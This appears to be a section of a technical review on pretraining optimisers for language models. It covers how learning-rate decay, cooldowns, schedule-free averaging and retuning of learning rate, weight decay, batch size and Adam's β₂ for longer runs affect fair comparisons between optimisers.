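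In *Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling*, Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) make the strongest theoretical case for equal data exponents. They trained a single layer, a simplified version of a language model's output layer, to reproduce labels chosen by a fixed "teacher" layer. They compared SGD, Adam, three intermediate methods, Muon, and SignGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry.

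The loss in this problem has two parts. The first is due to the layer not yet being confident enough in its answers, and it falls as the weights grow. The second is due to the weights not yet pointing in the same direction as the teacher's. At a fixed learning rate, the first and second parts fell with the number of steps t as t^(−0.35) and t^(−0.33) under SGD, and as t^(−0.48) and t^(−0.08) under Adam. In a long training run at a fixed rate, the second part dominates Adam's loss, which makes Adam's exponent appear far worse than SGD's.

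The difference disappeared when Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each amount of data. The loss then fell as D^(−0.34) with both optimisers. Their theory explains why. For a fixed batch size, the two parts are approximately proportional to

confidence part: (ηD)^(−1/(3−q))

direction part: η^(2/(3−q)) × D^(−(1−q)/(3−q))

The number q describes how the optimiser's rescaling of the gradient changes as the weights grow. It is 0 for SGD and ½ for an idealised Adam. A higher learning rate η reduces the confidence part but increases the direction part, and the best rate keeps the two in a fixed ratio. This requires η to be proportional to D^(−q/3). Both parts then scale as D^(−1/3), whatever the value of q.

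For six of the seven optimisers, the measured exponent was within 2.5% of one third. SignGD reached one third only when the batch size was also tuned. Learning-rate decay lowered the loss by 30–60% but left the exponent close to one third, as long as the peak rate stayed within a fixed multiple of the best constant rate. A better optimiser therefore provides a constant token multiplier in this problem. An experimenter who kept the learning rate fixed would wrongly conclude that the exponents differ.

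One third is also within the range of 0.28 to 0.37 from published fits to the Chinchilla data. But the problem has only one layer and no weight decay, and its loss can fall to zero, unlike a language model's. Adam's best learning rate also fell more slowly with training length, as D^(−0.25) compared with a reported D^(−0.32) for language models.

For AdamW, Muon and SOAP, a constant multiplier is the best working assumption. It fits Lee and colleagues' results and the steady gains that Qiu and colleagues found between 190 million and 1.4 billion parameters. But these optimisers all average past gradients over a fixed number of steps, and theory gives a reason to expect a different result when that number grows.

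### Momentum with a growing memory

Momentum adds a running sum of past gradients to each update, usually covering about ten steps. When batches are small and learning rates low, the true gradient hardly changes over those steps, so momentum has much the same effect as a higher learning rate. In *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD*, Ferbach, Everett and colleagues (2025) proved for a simplified regression problem that SGD with fixed momentum has the same scaling-law exponents as plain SGD, so momentum can improve only the constants.

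They proposed a method called DANA, for dimension-adapted Nesterov acceleration, in which the memory grows during the run. In its simplest form, the update at step t is

y ← (1 − δ/(1 + t)) y + g

w ← w − η [g + (1 + t)^(−κ) y]

Here g is the current gradient and y is the running sum. With the recommended δ = 8, the sum covers roughly the latest eighth of the run so far. In a shallow direction, the true gradient keeps the same sign for thousands of steps, so a long sum builds up speed there. The sum also accumulates noise, which the factor (1 + t)^(−κ) controls by giving the sum less weight as it grows.

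To work out the speed-up, Ferbach and colleagues showed that the loss depends on the number of steps through a kind of clock. For a batch of one example, the clock reads

1 + 2ηt + (∫₀ᵗ √γ(s) ds)²

where γ(s) is the weight on the running sum at step s. Plain SGD has only the first two terms, so its clock advances in proportion to t. In DANA, γ(s) is proportional to s^(−κ), and for κ below 1 the last term eventually dominates:

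(∫₀ᵗ s^(−κ/2) ds)² ∝ (t^(1−κ/2))² = t^(2−κ)

SGD therefore needs a number of steps proportional to t^(2−κ) to match t steps of DANA. With κ = 0.85, the exponent is 1.15. If the DANA run is ten times longer, the matching SGD run must be 14 times longer, so the token multiplier rises by about 40% for every tenfold increase. This is the faster rate of improvement in the earlier table.

Lowering κ increases the speed-up, but only down to a limit. At κ = 0, the clock advances as t², the classic result for accelerated gradient descent without noise, but this version diverges when gradients are noisy. Suppose that the curvature of the j-th steepest direction is proportional to j^(−c). After t steps, training has reached roughly t^(1/c) directions, those with curvature above about 1/t. The weight on the running sum has to fall at least as fast as the number of these directions grows, so κ must be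 at least 1/c. Because the speed-up disappears at κ = 1, improving on SGD requires c to be greater than 1. The best κ therefore depends on the data.

The theory also includes a case in which a short run doesn't show which optimiser will do better later. One version of DANA keeps the weight on the running sum constant, at about 1/d for a model with d parameters. It performs like SGD for about the first d steps, then starts to do better. Both methods converge to the same loss in this problem, so the advantage ends once both have reached it.

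For some kinds of data, the best time to stop training also depends on the optimiser. With a fixed compute budget, it is best to stop SGD when its progress slows, well before the model reaches its converged loss. DANA gets through the slow phase so much faster that it is best to continue until the model has roughly reached that loss.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the predictions on small LSTMs, an older type of language network. As predicted, training diverged for κ below 0.6, improved on SGD's exponent for κ between 0.6 and 0.9, and matched SGD from κ = 1 upwards. However, their baseline was SGD, which few developers use for language models.

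Some of the same researchers later combined the schedule with Adam in a method called ADANA (*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026). For transformers with small batches, κ ≈ 0.85 worked best, and the predicted exponent of 1.15 is at the low end of the 1.15 to 1.20 range that Everett and Qiu measured when comparing ADANA with AdamW.

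This agreement is encouraging but does not confirm the theory. The researchers chose κ because it gave a low loss, without deriving it from the curvature of a language model, and they describe the reason it works as an open problem. Everett and Qiu's figures also come from a version of ADANA with a changing weight decay and a shorter memory at the end of the run, neither of which is part of the theory. The best κ fell when the batches were larger and the gradients less noisy, so how fast ADANA gains on AdamW may depend on the batch size.

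## Experiments on learning-rate decay

A checkpoint saved 20 billion tokens into a 200-billion-token run has a higher loss than the final model of a run planned for 20 billion tokens, because its learning rate is still too high for the noise to die down. On a cosine schedule that ends at 10% of the peak learning rate, the rate at that point is still 98% of the peak.

In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of learning-rate decay. They trained a 610-million-parameter model with AdamW on 20 tokens per parameter, either holding the learning rate constant after warmup or lowering it linearly to zero.

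| Peak learning rate | Loss, constant rate | Loss, linear decay to zero | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0040 | 2.850 | 2.571 | 0.279 |
| 0.0020 | 2.768 | 2.573 | 0.195 |
| 0.0010 | 2.722 | 2.590 | 0.132 |
| 0.00051 | 2.711 | 2.633 | 0.078 |
| 0.00025 | 2.739 | 2.714 | 0.025 |

With the best peak rate for each schedule, decay lowers the loss by 0.14 nats. That is more than three times the reduction from a token multiplier of 1.4 for a 1-billion-parameter model at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, so the effect of mishandled decay can easily exceed the difference between two optimisers. The penalty for a checkpoint from a longer run is probably nearer 0.28 nats, because its developer will have chosen a peak rate that works well with decay, such as 0.0040.

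### How decay can reverse a ranking

In the table, the run at a learning rate of 0.00051 has a loss 0.14 nats lower than the run at 0.0040 before decay, but 0.06 nats higher after it. Both runs used AdamW, but the same reversal can happen between two optimisers if one makes noisier updates or works best at a higher learning rate. That optimiser's loss falls more during decay, so a comparison partway through the run underrates it. Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of different optimisers cross, sometimes more than once, as the learning rate fell.

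The bias can also arise when the schedule is measured in one unit, such as steps, and the result in another, such as hours. Suppose a baseline and a new method both run for 100,000 steps with linear decay to zero and end at the same loss. If the baseline takes 100 hours and the new method takes 80, the new method seems to save a fifth of the time. But at 80 hours the baseline's learning rate is still a fifth of its peak, and a baseline whose schedule ended at 80 hours might have reached the same loss. Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, found this flaw in several of the papers whose methods they tested.

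### Six methods against a fully decayed baseline

Kaddour and colleagues compared six methods for speeding up training against an ordinary AdamW baseline, with budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours on a single GPU. In every run, the learning rate depended on the share of the budget used and finished decaying as the budget ran out. To make times comparable across machines, they multiplied the number of steps by the time per step on a reference machine. They also tuned each method's hyperparameters.

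Layer stacking and layer dropping save time by using only part of the network. Layer stacking starts with a shallow model and doubles its depth during training by copying the layers, while layer dropping skips layers at random. Selective backprop chooses training examples with a high loss, and RHO loss chooses those whose loss is high compared with that of a small model trained on separate text. The optimiser Lion uses only the sign of an average of gradients, while the optimiser Sophia divides such an average by an estimate of the curvature.

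The researchers pretrained a 120-million-parameter version of BERT with every method. They also pretrained T5-Base, a text-to-text model, with every method except the two that select examples. They then fine-tuned BERT on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and T5 on Super-Natural-Instructions, a test of following written instructions. Each score is an average over three runs.

| Method | GLUE, 6 h | GLUE, 12 h | GLUE, 24 h | Instructions, 6 h | Instructions, 12 h | Instructions, 24 h |
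|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| Layer stacking | 76.8 | 78.4 | 79.4 | 38.9 | 39.2 | 38.9 |
| Layer dropping | 76.8 | 78.1 | 78.6 | 31.5 | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| Selective backprop | 75.3 | 76.6 | 77.9 | – | – | – |
| RHO loss | 75.7 | 76.5 | 77.8 | – | – | – |
| Lion | 62.0 | 72.0 | 71.4 | 20.8 | 30.7 | 33.7 |
| Sophia | 73.9 | 71.1 | 72.3 | 26.7 | 31.5 | 34.1 |

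For BERT, Lion and Sophia ran in a different number format, in which the baseline scored 77.0, 77.8 and 77.9.

Layer stacking was the only method that consistently reached a lower training loss than the baseline on both models, but the gap had almost closed by 24 hours. On the instruction test, it was 4.7 points ahead of the baseline at 6 hours, 0.9 ahead at 12 hours, and 0.6 behind at 24 hours.

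After 24 hours, the example-selection methods had validation losses of 2.18 and 2.16, higher than the baseline's 2.10, partly because they spend time choosing examples. When Kaddour and colleagues left this time out of a 12-hour budget, RHO loss reached a slightly lower validation loss than the baseline (2.19 against 2.21) but still scored lower on GLUE. They also found no speed-up from Sophia over AdamW, even when they ignored the time spent estimating the curvature. Sophia's inventors had reported that it was twice as fast.

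They conclude that none of the methods improved the fine-tuned results at 24 hours. Layer stacking may be an exception on GLUE, where it went from 0.3 points behind the baseline to 1.1 ahead as the budget grew. But the baseline's scores at 24 hours had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so this lead could be chance. The researchers also describe Lion and Sophia as performing about as well as the baseline on BERT. This is true on SuperGLUE, a harder set of tasks, but on GLUE both were more than five points behind at 24 hours.

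These results show that a well-tuned baseline with a finished schedule is hard to beat. It remains unclear how much of the earlier gains came from unfinished schedules, because the small models, the single processor and the new tuning could also have changed the outcome.

### Fitting the schedule to the budget

In *Budgeted Training*, Li, Yumer and Ramanan (2019) tested the effect of the schedule alone on image models trained with SGD. One of their schedules divides the learning rate by ten halfway through 200 passes over CIFAR-10, a set of small images. When they stopped at 100 passes, before the drop had taken effect, the model classified 87.5% of the validation images correctly. When they compressed the schedule to fit the 100 passes, the model reached 93.9%. Compressing it to 20 passes gave 90.7%, which is still better than 100 passes without decay.

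*Budgeted Training* recommends linear decay to zero, timed to end with the budget. With 1% of the full budget, it gave 66.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 57.5% for a constant rate. On ImageNet, a much larger set of images, linear decay reached 30.6% with 1% of the budget, while a compressed schedule with two sudden drops reached 20.4%. With the full budget, both reached 69.3%. Cosine decay and a nearly linear polynomial came within half a point of linear decay on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 10% or more. The evidence favours lowering the rate smoothly to about zero within the budget, but gives little reason to prefer one smooth shape over another.

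Li, Yumer and Ramanan also found that early progress was a poor predictor of the final result. AMSGrad, a variant of Adam with a far higher effective learning rate, lowered the training loss faster at first than SGD with linear decay, but SGD finished ahead at every budget.

At the end of each budget, the gradient over the whole training set had also shrunk almost to zero, even in runs much too short to reach the best accuracy. A near-zero gradient, like a flat loss curve, can therefore result from the learning-rate schedule.

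### Results at several training lengths

Suppose an experimenter wants to know how good a 1-billion-parameter model is after training on 20, 40, 80 and 160 billion tokens. Four separate runs, each with its own learning-rate schedule, take 300 billion tokens in total.

Training at a constant learning rate with a short decay at the end, called a cooldown, takes less compute than a separate full run for each training length. A single run at a constant rate saves checkpoints at 16, 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens. A separate branch from each checkpoint then lowers the rate to zero, giving finished runs of 20, 40, 80 and 160 billion tokens, with the cooldown as the last fifth of each. The constant part takes 128 billion tokens and the cooldowns 60 billion, for a total of 188 billion. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues, 2024)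 estimated that with 10% cooldowns, the Chinchilla experiments would have taken 2.4 × 10²³ operations instead of 5.6 × 10²³.

A schedule-free method needs no decay at all, so one run of 160 billion tokens covers all four lengths. Defazio and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2024. It keeps two sets of parameters, z and x, and computes the gradient at a mixture of them:

y = (1 − β) z + β x

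The optimiser uses this gradient to move z at a constant learning rate. The finished model is x, the running average of all z's positions. Averaging cancels much of the noise that decay would otherwise remove. The gradient is taken at a mix of z and x, which is close to x at the usual β of 0.9. *ScheduleFree+* (Defazio, 2026) reports that the method works extremely badly without this mixing. The paper's new version adds ordinary momentum, which allows larger batches, and sets the learning rate automatically.

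| Approach | Tokens for all four lengths | Loss compared with linear decay to zero | Source of the loss comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs, linear decay to zero | 300 billion | – | – |
| Separate runs, cosine decay to 10% of peak | 300 billion | 0.7% higher at 20 tokens per parameter | Bergsma and colleagues |
| Constant rate with cooldowns | 188 billion | 0.8% higher at 80 tokens per parameter | Bergsma and colleagues |
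| ScheduleFree+ | 160 billion | slightly higher for larger models at 20 tokens per parameter, lower at 1,000 | Defazio |

Bergsma and colleagues used the 610-million-parameter model for both comparisons, and Defazio used models of 120 million to 2 billion parameters.

Whether linear decay to zero is best depends on the length of training. At 2 tokens per parameter, Bergsma and colleagues got a lower loss by stopping the decay at 10% of the peak learning rate. Decay to zero was better at 20 tokens per parameter, and its advantage grew in longer runs. A model trained with decay to zero on 80 tokens per parameter reached a lower loss, with 60% less compute, than one trained with decay to 10% on 200. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of decay to zero, because both runs used the same peak rate, which favoured it. For a 111-million-parameter model at 200 tokens per parameter, the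 advantage was 2.8% at that peak rate but 1.6% when each schedule used its own best rate.

Hägele and colleagues found that a 20% cooldown matched cosine decay to 10% in a 210-million-parameter model at several training lengths. In a run of 200,000 steps, a cooldown of only 10,000 steps almost matched cosine. A billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had nearly the same average benchmark score with either schedule, 46.2 with the cooldown and 46.3 with cosine. But cosine decay to 10% is a weaker baseline than decay to zero, which explains why Bergsma and colleagues still found a gap. Lower loss may not always mean better benchmark results. When Hägele and colleagues used cosine decay to zero for the billion-parameter model, its score fell to 45.9, a difference small enough to be chance.

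Independent tests of the 2024 schedule-free method were less favourable. Hägele and colleagues found that its performance depended heavily on its momentum settings. With one setting, the loss rose towards the end of the run, and with a better one it was still no lower than with a cooldown. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi trained 124-million-parameter models on 1 to 17 billion tokens. With small batches, the schedule-free method beat AdamW with cosine decay in the shortest run but generally trailed it in longer ones. With batches eight times larger, it trailed even in the short runs.

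ScheduleFree+ does best in very long runs. For a 120-million-parameter model trained on about 1,000 tokens per parameter, Defazio found that linear decay needed a 45% longer run to reach the same loss as ScheduleFree+. At 100 tokens per parameter, ScheduleFree+ beat linear decay in models of up to a billion parameters but not at 2 billion. The version used for the longest runs gradually raises β from 0.8 to 0.965 over a period chosen in advance, so it still depends somewhat on the planned length. However, ScheduleFree+ also beat the schedules at 1,000 tokens per parameter with β fixed.

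The method's inventor produced these results, and the baseline may not have been fully tuned. In a 500-billion-token run, Defazio tuned the learning rate for linear decay but kept the weight decay at 0.05, the value used in runs of about 8 billion tokens. All the comparisons also used AdamW or a close variant, so they do not show whether averaging or a cooldown would affect Muon and SOAP equally.

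### Why decay helps

A simple theory of convex optimisation accounts for much of this behaviour. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) compared the loss curves of language models with an upper bound on the loss of SGD in convex problems. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl. Its sides may have sharp creases, but it has no separate dips where training could get stuck.

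The bound has two parts. One reflects the distance still to travel, and it shrinks as the learning rates of all the steps add up. The other comes from the gradients' size and noise, and it depends most on the last steps, because later steps have had little chance to correct them. At a constant rate, the step k places from the end contributes in proportion to 1/k, so the contributions add up to

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(T − 1)

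for a run of T steps. This sum grows roughly as the logarithm of T and reaches 11.4 after 50,000 steps. Linear decay to zero makes the last steps very small. With the same peak rate, their contributions then add up to about 4/3, however long the run.

The best peak rate balances the two parts. With that rate, the bound for a constant schedule is

excess loss ≤ (R G / √T) × √(2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(T − 1))

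where R is the distance from the starting point to the minimum and G is the typical size of the gradient. At 50,000 steps, the square root on the right is about 3.5. Putting the other schedules into the general formula gives about 2.2 for a 20% cooldown and 2.0 for linear decay to zero. This matches the experiments, in which a cooldown brings most of the benefit of decay and linear decay adds a little more.

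The theory also predicts how to set the learning rate:

| Change | Predicted best learning rate |
|---|---|
| Four times as many steps, same type of schedule | half as high |
| Linear decay instead of a 20% cooldown | about twice as high |
| Constant-rate run extended to twice its planned length | 0.525 times the old rate for the added steps |
| Constant-rate run extended to four times its planned length | 0.375 times the old rate for the added steps |

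Schaipp and colleagues tested the second prediction on a 124-million-parameter model trained for 50,000 steps. The best rate for linear decay was about twice that for a 20% cooldown, as predicted, and linear decay reached a final loss of 2.954 nats, compared with 2.966 for the cooldown. When they extended 50,000-step runs to 100,000 and 200,000 steps, lowering the rate as the theory recommends improved the loss by about 0.01 nats, which would otherwise have taken 6–7% more training. A constant-rate run therefore still depends on its planned length, because the best rate for a long run is too low for a short one.

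Other predictions fit less well. The theory puts the best peak rate for linear decay at three to four times the best constant rate, but in the table from Bergsma and colleagues it is about eight times as high. They also found that the best peak rate for decay to zero hardly changed between 2 and 200 tokens per parameter, whereas the theory predicts a tenfold fall when the number of steps grows a hundredfold. The theory describes SGD on a convex loss, but these experiments used AdamW on a non-convex loss. Schaipp and colleagues acknowledge that the theory cannot explain differences between optimisers, so it cannot predict which optimiser will gain more from decay.

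### Using intermediate checkpoints

An intermediate checkpoint can show whether a run is stable and whether it is progressing as fast as an earlier run with the same optimiser, schedule and planned length. But it cannot show which of two optimisers would be better for a run planned to end at that point.

A cooldown can make a comparison at an intermediate checkpoint much fairer. In a 200-billion-token run at a constant rate, an experimenter could branch off at 16 billion tokens and lower the rate to zero by 20 billion. The branch adds 2% to the compute used by the main run. Some bias remains because the peak rate suits the longer run. By the square-root rule, the best rate for 20 billion tokens would be about three times higher, and a rate that is too low may worsen one optimiser's results more than another's.

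Averaging recent checkpoints takes no extra training. Hägele and colleagues found that averages taken during a long cosine run came close to the final losses of shorter cosine runs. Averaging also lowered the loss considerably during a constant-rate run, but a cooldown lowered it further. These tests used only AdamW, and averaging could help one optimiser more than another. The most reliable way to compare optimisers at 20 billion tokens is still to give each a separate run of that length, with the peak rate tuned for it and the decay finished by the end.

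## Experiments on retuning for training length

Developers tune hyperparameters on short runs and reuse them in long ones. But the best learning rate, weight decay and batch size all change with training length, and the best β₂ in Adam changes with the batch size. Reusing settings in a long run therefore harms an optimiser more if its best settings change a lot with training length.

### Learning rate

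In *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*, Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2024) varied the peak learning rate and the training length in more than 250 runs. They used Adam to train models with 50 million to 2.7 billion parameters on 25 to 800 billion tokens, almost always in batches of 524,000 tokens. At each length, they fitted a parabola to the final loss as a function of the logarithm of the learning rate and took its lowest point as the best rate. For a model with 350 million parameters, the best rate fell from about 0.00060 at 50 billion tokens to 0.00024 at 400 billion.

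For models with at least 760 million parameters, they fitted the formula

best learning rate ≈ 0.00155 × N^−0.23 × D^−0.32

with N in billions of parameters and D in billions of tokens. Suppose a developer tunes a 1-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens and then trains it on 1 trillion. The best rate is about 0.00074 for the short run and 0.00017 for the long one, so the reused rate is

100^0.32 ≈ 4.4

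times too high. Both lengths lie outside the range that Bjorck and colleagues tested for models of this size, which was 25 to 200 billion tokens. The exponent also varied with model size. It was 0.32 for the models with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, 0.42 for the one with 2.7 billion, and 0.65 to 0.70 for the two smallest. A developer who measured the trend on a very small model would therefore lower the rate too much for a large one.

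For the 50-million-parameter model, Bjorck and colleagues used the trend in the best learning rate at 25, 50 and 100 billion tokens to predict the best rates at 200, 400 and 800 billion. The predictions were within about 15%, whereas keeping the 100-billion-token rate for 800 billion tokens would have given an error of more than 250%. Repeating 25 billion tokens two or four times lowered the best rate about as much as training on the same total amount of fresh text, so the total length of training seems to matter more than the number of distinct tokens.

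Other experiments also show the best learning rate falling as training gets longer, but the size of the change varies. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports an exponent of about one third and finds the theoretical value of one half too large. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) reports only a slight downward trend in mixtures of experts trained on up to 100 billion tokens. *Straight to Zero* found that the best peak rate hardly changed when the learning rate decayed linearly to zero.

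Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, found an effect of training length while studying model width, the size of the vectors inside a network. They measured how the best learning rate changes with width, first training every model for 50,000 steps and then training each for the compute-optimal length of 20 tokens per parameter. They did this for three optimisers, each with four schemes for scaling the initial weights and layer outputs. In all twelve cases, the exponent relating the best learning rate to width was lower at the compute-optimal length, by between 0.01 and 0.89, with a median difference of 0.46. At that median, a developer who extrapolated the 50,000-step trend to a compute-optimal run of a model eight times as wide would set the learning rate 8^0.46 ≈ 2.6 times too high.

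The difference arises because wider models need more steps to reach 20 tokens per parameter. With the batch size and number of layers fixed, the number of steps grows roughly as the square of the width. If width and training length affect the best rate independently, a difference of 0.46 in the width exponent means the best rate falls as steps^−0.23.

### Weight decay

Weight decay controls how long past updates persist in the model, because multiplying the parameters by 1 − ηλ at each step also shrinks the influence of every earlier update. The parameters are in effect a running average of updates over the last 1/(ηλ) steps or so. A run has D/B steps, where B is the batch size in tokens, so the average covers this share of it:

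τ = B / (ηλD)

With a peak learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, the average covers about 10,000 steps, or roughly a quarter of a 38,000-step run. A longer average cancels more of the noise in the updates, while a shorter one removes the influence of the random starting point and the poor early updates sooner.

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, trained about 400 models to find the best share. The models had 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters and trained with AdamW, mostly on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. The fitted law was

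best τ ≈ 1.08 × (D/N)^−0.52

The best average covers a little over a fifth of the run at 20 tokens per parameter and about 7% at 200. This share falls as D^−0.52 while the run grows as D, so the number of steps covered still grows, as D^0.48. With the model, batch size and learning rate fixed, the best weight decay λ therefore falls as D^−0.48, or by a factor of three for a run ten times as long. Everett and Qiu found nearly the same relation. The law also held for models left out of the fit, one of which took a thousand times as much compute as the smallest model at 20 tokens per parameter.

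The learning rate and weight decay appear in τ only as a product, so lowering either one lengthens the average. If the weight decay λ is fixed, the law implies that the best learning rate falls as D^−0.48. Bjorck and colleagues kept λ at 0.1, so part of the fall in their best learning rate may have compensated for a weight decay that was too strong for long runs. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Everett, Xiao and colleagues found that the best learning rate fell with training length even without weight decay.

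A developer who applies both corrections in full may overcorrect. If the learning rate falls as D^−0.32 and the weight decay as D^−0.48, then τ falls only as D^−0.20, which leaves the average too long according to the *Power Lines* law. Bergsma and colleagues instead recommend adjusting only the weight decay. For a 111-million-parameter model at 200 tokens per parameter, the default settings gave a loss of 2.810. Tuning the learning rate lowered it to 2.808, and tuning the weight decay lowered it to 2.805.

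### Critical batch size

A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, which allows a larger step, but processing it takes more compute. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out when the extra compute stops being worthwhile. Let G be the true gradient, H the Hessian, and Σ the covariance of the gradients of single examples. If SGD takes a step of size ε using a batch of B examples, the expected change in loss is approximately

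−ε|G|² + ½ε² [GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B]

The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the cost of overshooting, which noise increases. With the best ε, the progress per step is

maximum progress / (1 + B_noise / B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG

If the curvature is the same in every direction, the noise scale B_noise simplifies to tr(Σ)/|G|², the total variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient. Doubling the batch size almost doubles the progress per step when the batch is much smaller than the noise scale, but adds almost nothing when it is much larger.

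Over a whole run, the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss is

D = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

D_min is the number of tokens needed with very small batches. At the critical batch size, B_crit, training needs twice D_min tokens and twice the minimum number of steps. McCandlish and colleagues predicted that B_crit would be close to the noise scale averaged over the run. They confirmed this to within about a factor of ten on tasks including image recognition, language modelling and video games.

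The noise scale grew as the loss fell. As a model improves, the true gradient shrinks, but the gradients of individual examples still point in different directions, so the ratio of noise to signal rises. Models that stop far from convergence can therefore use smaller batches efficiently than models trained to convergence. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* that this is why small batches work well in language-model training, whereas the usual advice in convex optimisation is to enlarge the batch near the minimum.

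In the *Power Lines* experiments, models of different sizes had different critical batch sizes at the same loss, which contradicts Kaplan and colleagues' treatment of the critical batch size as a function of the loss alone. The number of training tokens, D, was a much better predictor, and the critical batch size grew as about D^0.46. Hanlin Zhang and others had found an exponent of 0.47 with a constant learning rate and no weight decay. In *Power Lines*, the batch size that gave the lowest loss for a fixed number of tokens also grew, as about D^0.4.

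The fitted *Power Lines* law gives these values:

| Minimum training tokens | Critical batch size | Extra tokens with batches of 0.5 million | Extra tokens with batches of 4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 5.5 million | 9% | 72% |
| 200 billion | 16 million | 3% | 25% |

A batch of 4 million tokens is therefore wasteful for the short training run but fairly efficient for the long one. An experimenter who copies the batch size of a long run into a short test will test optimisers with batches that are too large. This can change the result, since *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) found that the ranking of optimisers changes with batch size.

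An older result fits the law. The inventors of LAMB, an optimiser for large batches, used it to train BERT on about 85 billion tokens and reported no further speed-up when they doubled the batch from 8.4 to 16.8 million tokens. For that training length, Bergsma and colleagues estimate a critical batch size of about 12 million tokens.

### Adam's β₂

Adam's running average of squared gradients has a memory measured in steps, so changing the batch size changes how many tokens it covers. Marek and colleagues propose keeping its half-life fixed in tokens. The half-life h is the number of tokens after which a gradient's contribution to the average has halved, which gives

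β₂ = 2^(−B/h)

With β₂ = 0.95 and batches of 524,000 tokens, the half-life is 13.5 steps, or about 7 million tokens. To keep the same half-life in tokens with batches an eighth of the size, β₂ has to rise to about 0.994.

Marek and colleagues based the rule on a 30-million-parameter model trained on 600 million tokens, with batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences. At each batch size, they searched over the learning rate and Adam's averaging coefficients, β₁ and β₂. They then trained a 124-million-parameter model with batches of one sequence instead of 512, raising β₂ to 0.9999 in line with the rule. The lowest loss was similar at both batch sizes. Bergsma and colleagues kept β₂ at 0.95 and found that very small batches gave worse results than theory predicted. They suspected that this was partly because of the value of β₂.

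The rule concerns batch size, so it affects longer runs only if the developer enlarges the batch. For a run ten times as long, the D^0.4 law gives a batch 2.5 times as large, and keeping the half-life fixed in tokens then lowers β₂ from 0.95 to about 0.88. That may be too low. Everett and Qiu kept the batch size fixed and found that longer runs generally favour longer memory, which suggests that the half-life in tokens should also grow with training length, but Marek and colleagues did not test this.

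### Unequal penalties

The results of Everett, Xiao and colleagues suggest that the best settings for different optimisers change by quite different factors as runs get longer, so reusing the settings from a short run would probably harm some optimisers more than others. In the table below, the second column averages the difference in width exponents over the four schemes, and the third halves this average to get the exponent for the number of steps. The last column roughly estimates how much the loss would rise if a learning rate were reused in a run with 100 times as many steps. It assumes that each optimiser is as sensitive to a wrong rate as Bjorck and colleagues' 350-million-parameter model was at 100 billion tokens, where a rate off by a factor of two raised the loss by about 0.007 nats.

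| Optimiser | Average difference in width exponents | Best rate falls as | Reused rate too high by | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.21 | steps^−0.10 | 1.6 times | 0.003 |
| Adafactor | 0.46 | steps^−0.23 | 2.9 times | 0.017 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.70 | steps^−0.35 | 5.0 times | 0.04 |

Adafactor is a relative of Adam that stores less information about past gradients. In this example, reusing the learning rate would make its loss 0.014 nats higher than Adam's even if the two were equally good when tuned. For comparison, a token multiplier of 1.4 corresponds to about 0.018 nats for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens.

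The exponents are uncertain, especially for SGD, whose losses varied erratically with model size. Adam's exponent of 0.10 is also much smaller than the 0.32 that Bjorck and colleagues measured, perhaps partly because one group used weight decay and the other didn't. Neither group tested Muon or SOAP, so the table does not show which current optimiser would suffer most.

### The argument from wide optima

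Retuning may matter little, because the loss barely changes near the best settings. The *Power Lines* results support this for moderate changes in length. In the 111-million-parameter example, retuning for a run ten times the compute-optimal length improved the loss by at most 0.005 nats. By the refitted loss law of Besiroglu and colleagues, this is equivalent to about 4% of the training tokens. The standard deviation between random seeds was up to 0.003 nats, which is not much smaller than the improvement.

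Small batches make tuning easier still. Marek and colleagues found that a much wider range of learning rates and momentum settings worked well with single-sequence batches than with batches of 512. Developers who need large batches to train quickly cannot take advantage of this.

The reply is weaker for large changes in training length. Loss is roughly a quadratic function of the logarithm of the learning rate, so doubling the error in that logarithm quadruples the loss penalty. The table below applies the D^−0.32 law to two loss curves, both measured at 100 billion tokens. The lower estimate comes from the 350-million-parameter model and the higher one from a 7-billion-parameter model with the architecture of Meta's first Llama.

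| Long run compared with tuning run | Reused rate too high by | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times as long | 1.6 times | 0.003–0.006 |
| 10 times as long | 2.1 times | 0.008–0.016 |
| 100 times as long | 4.4 times | 0.03–0.06 |

These estimates are probably too high for the longest runs, because Bjorck and colleagues found that the parabolas flatten as training gets longer. But even the lower figure for the hundredfold case is large for a run of 1 trillion tokens, because by the refitted law such a run ends only about 0.085 nats above its converged loss.

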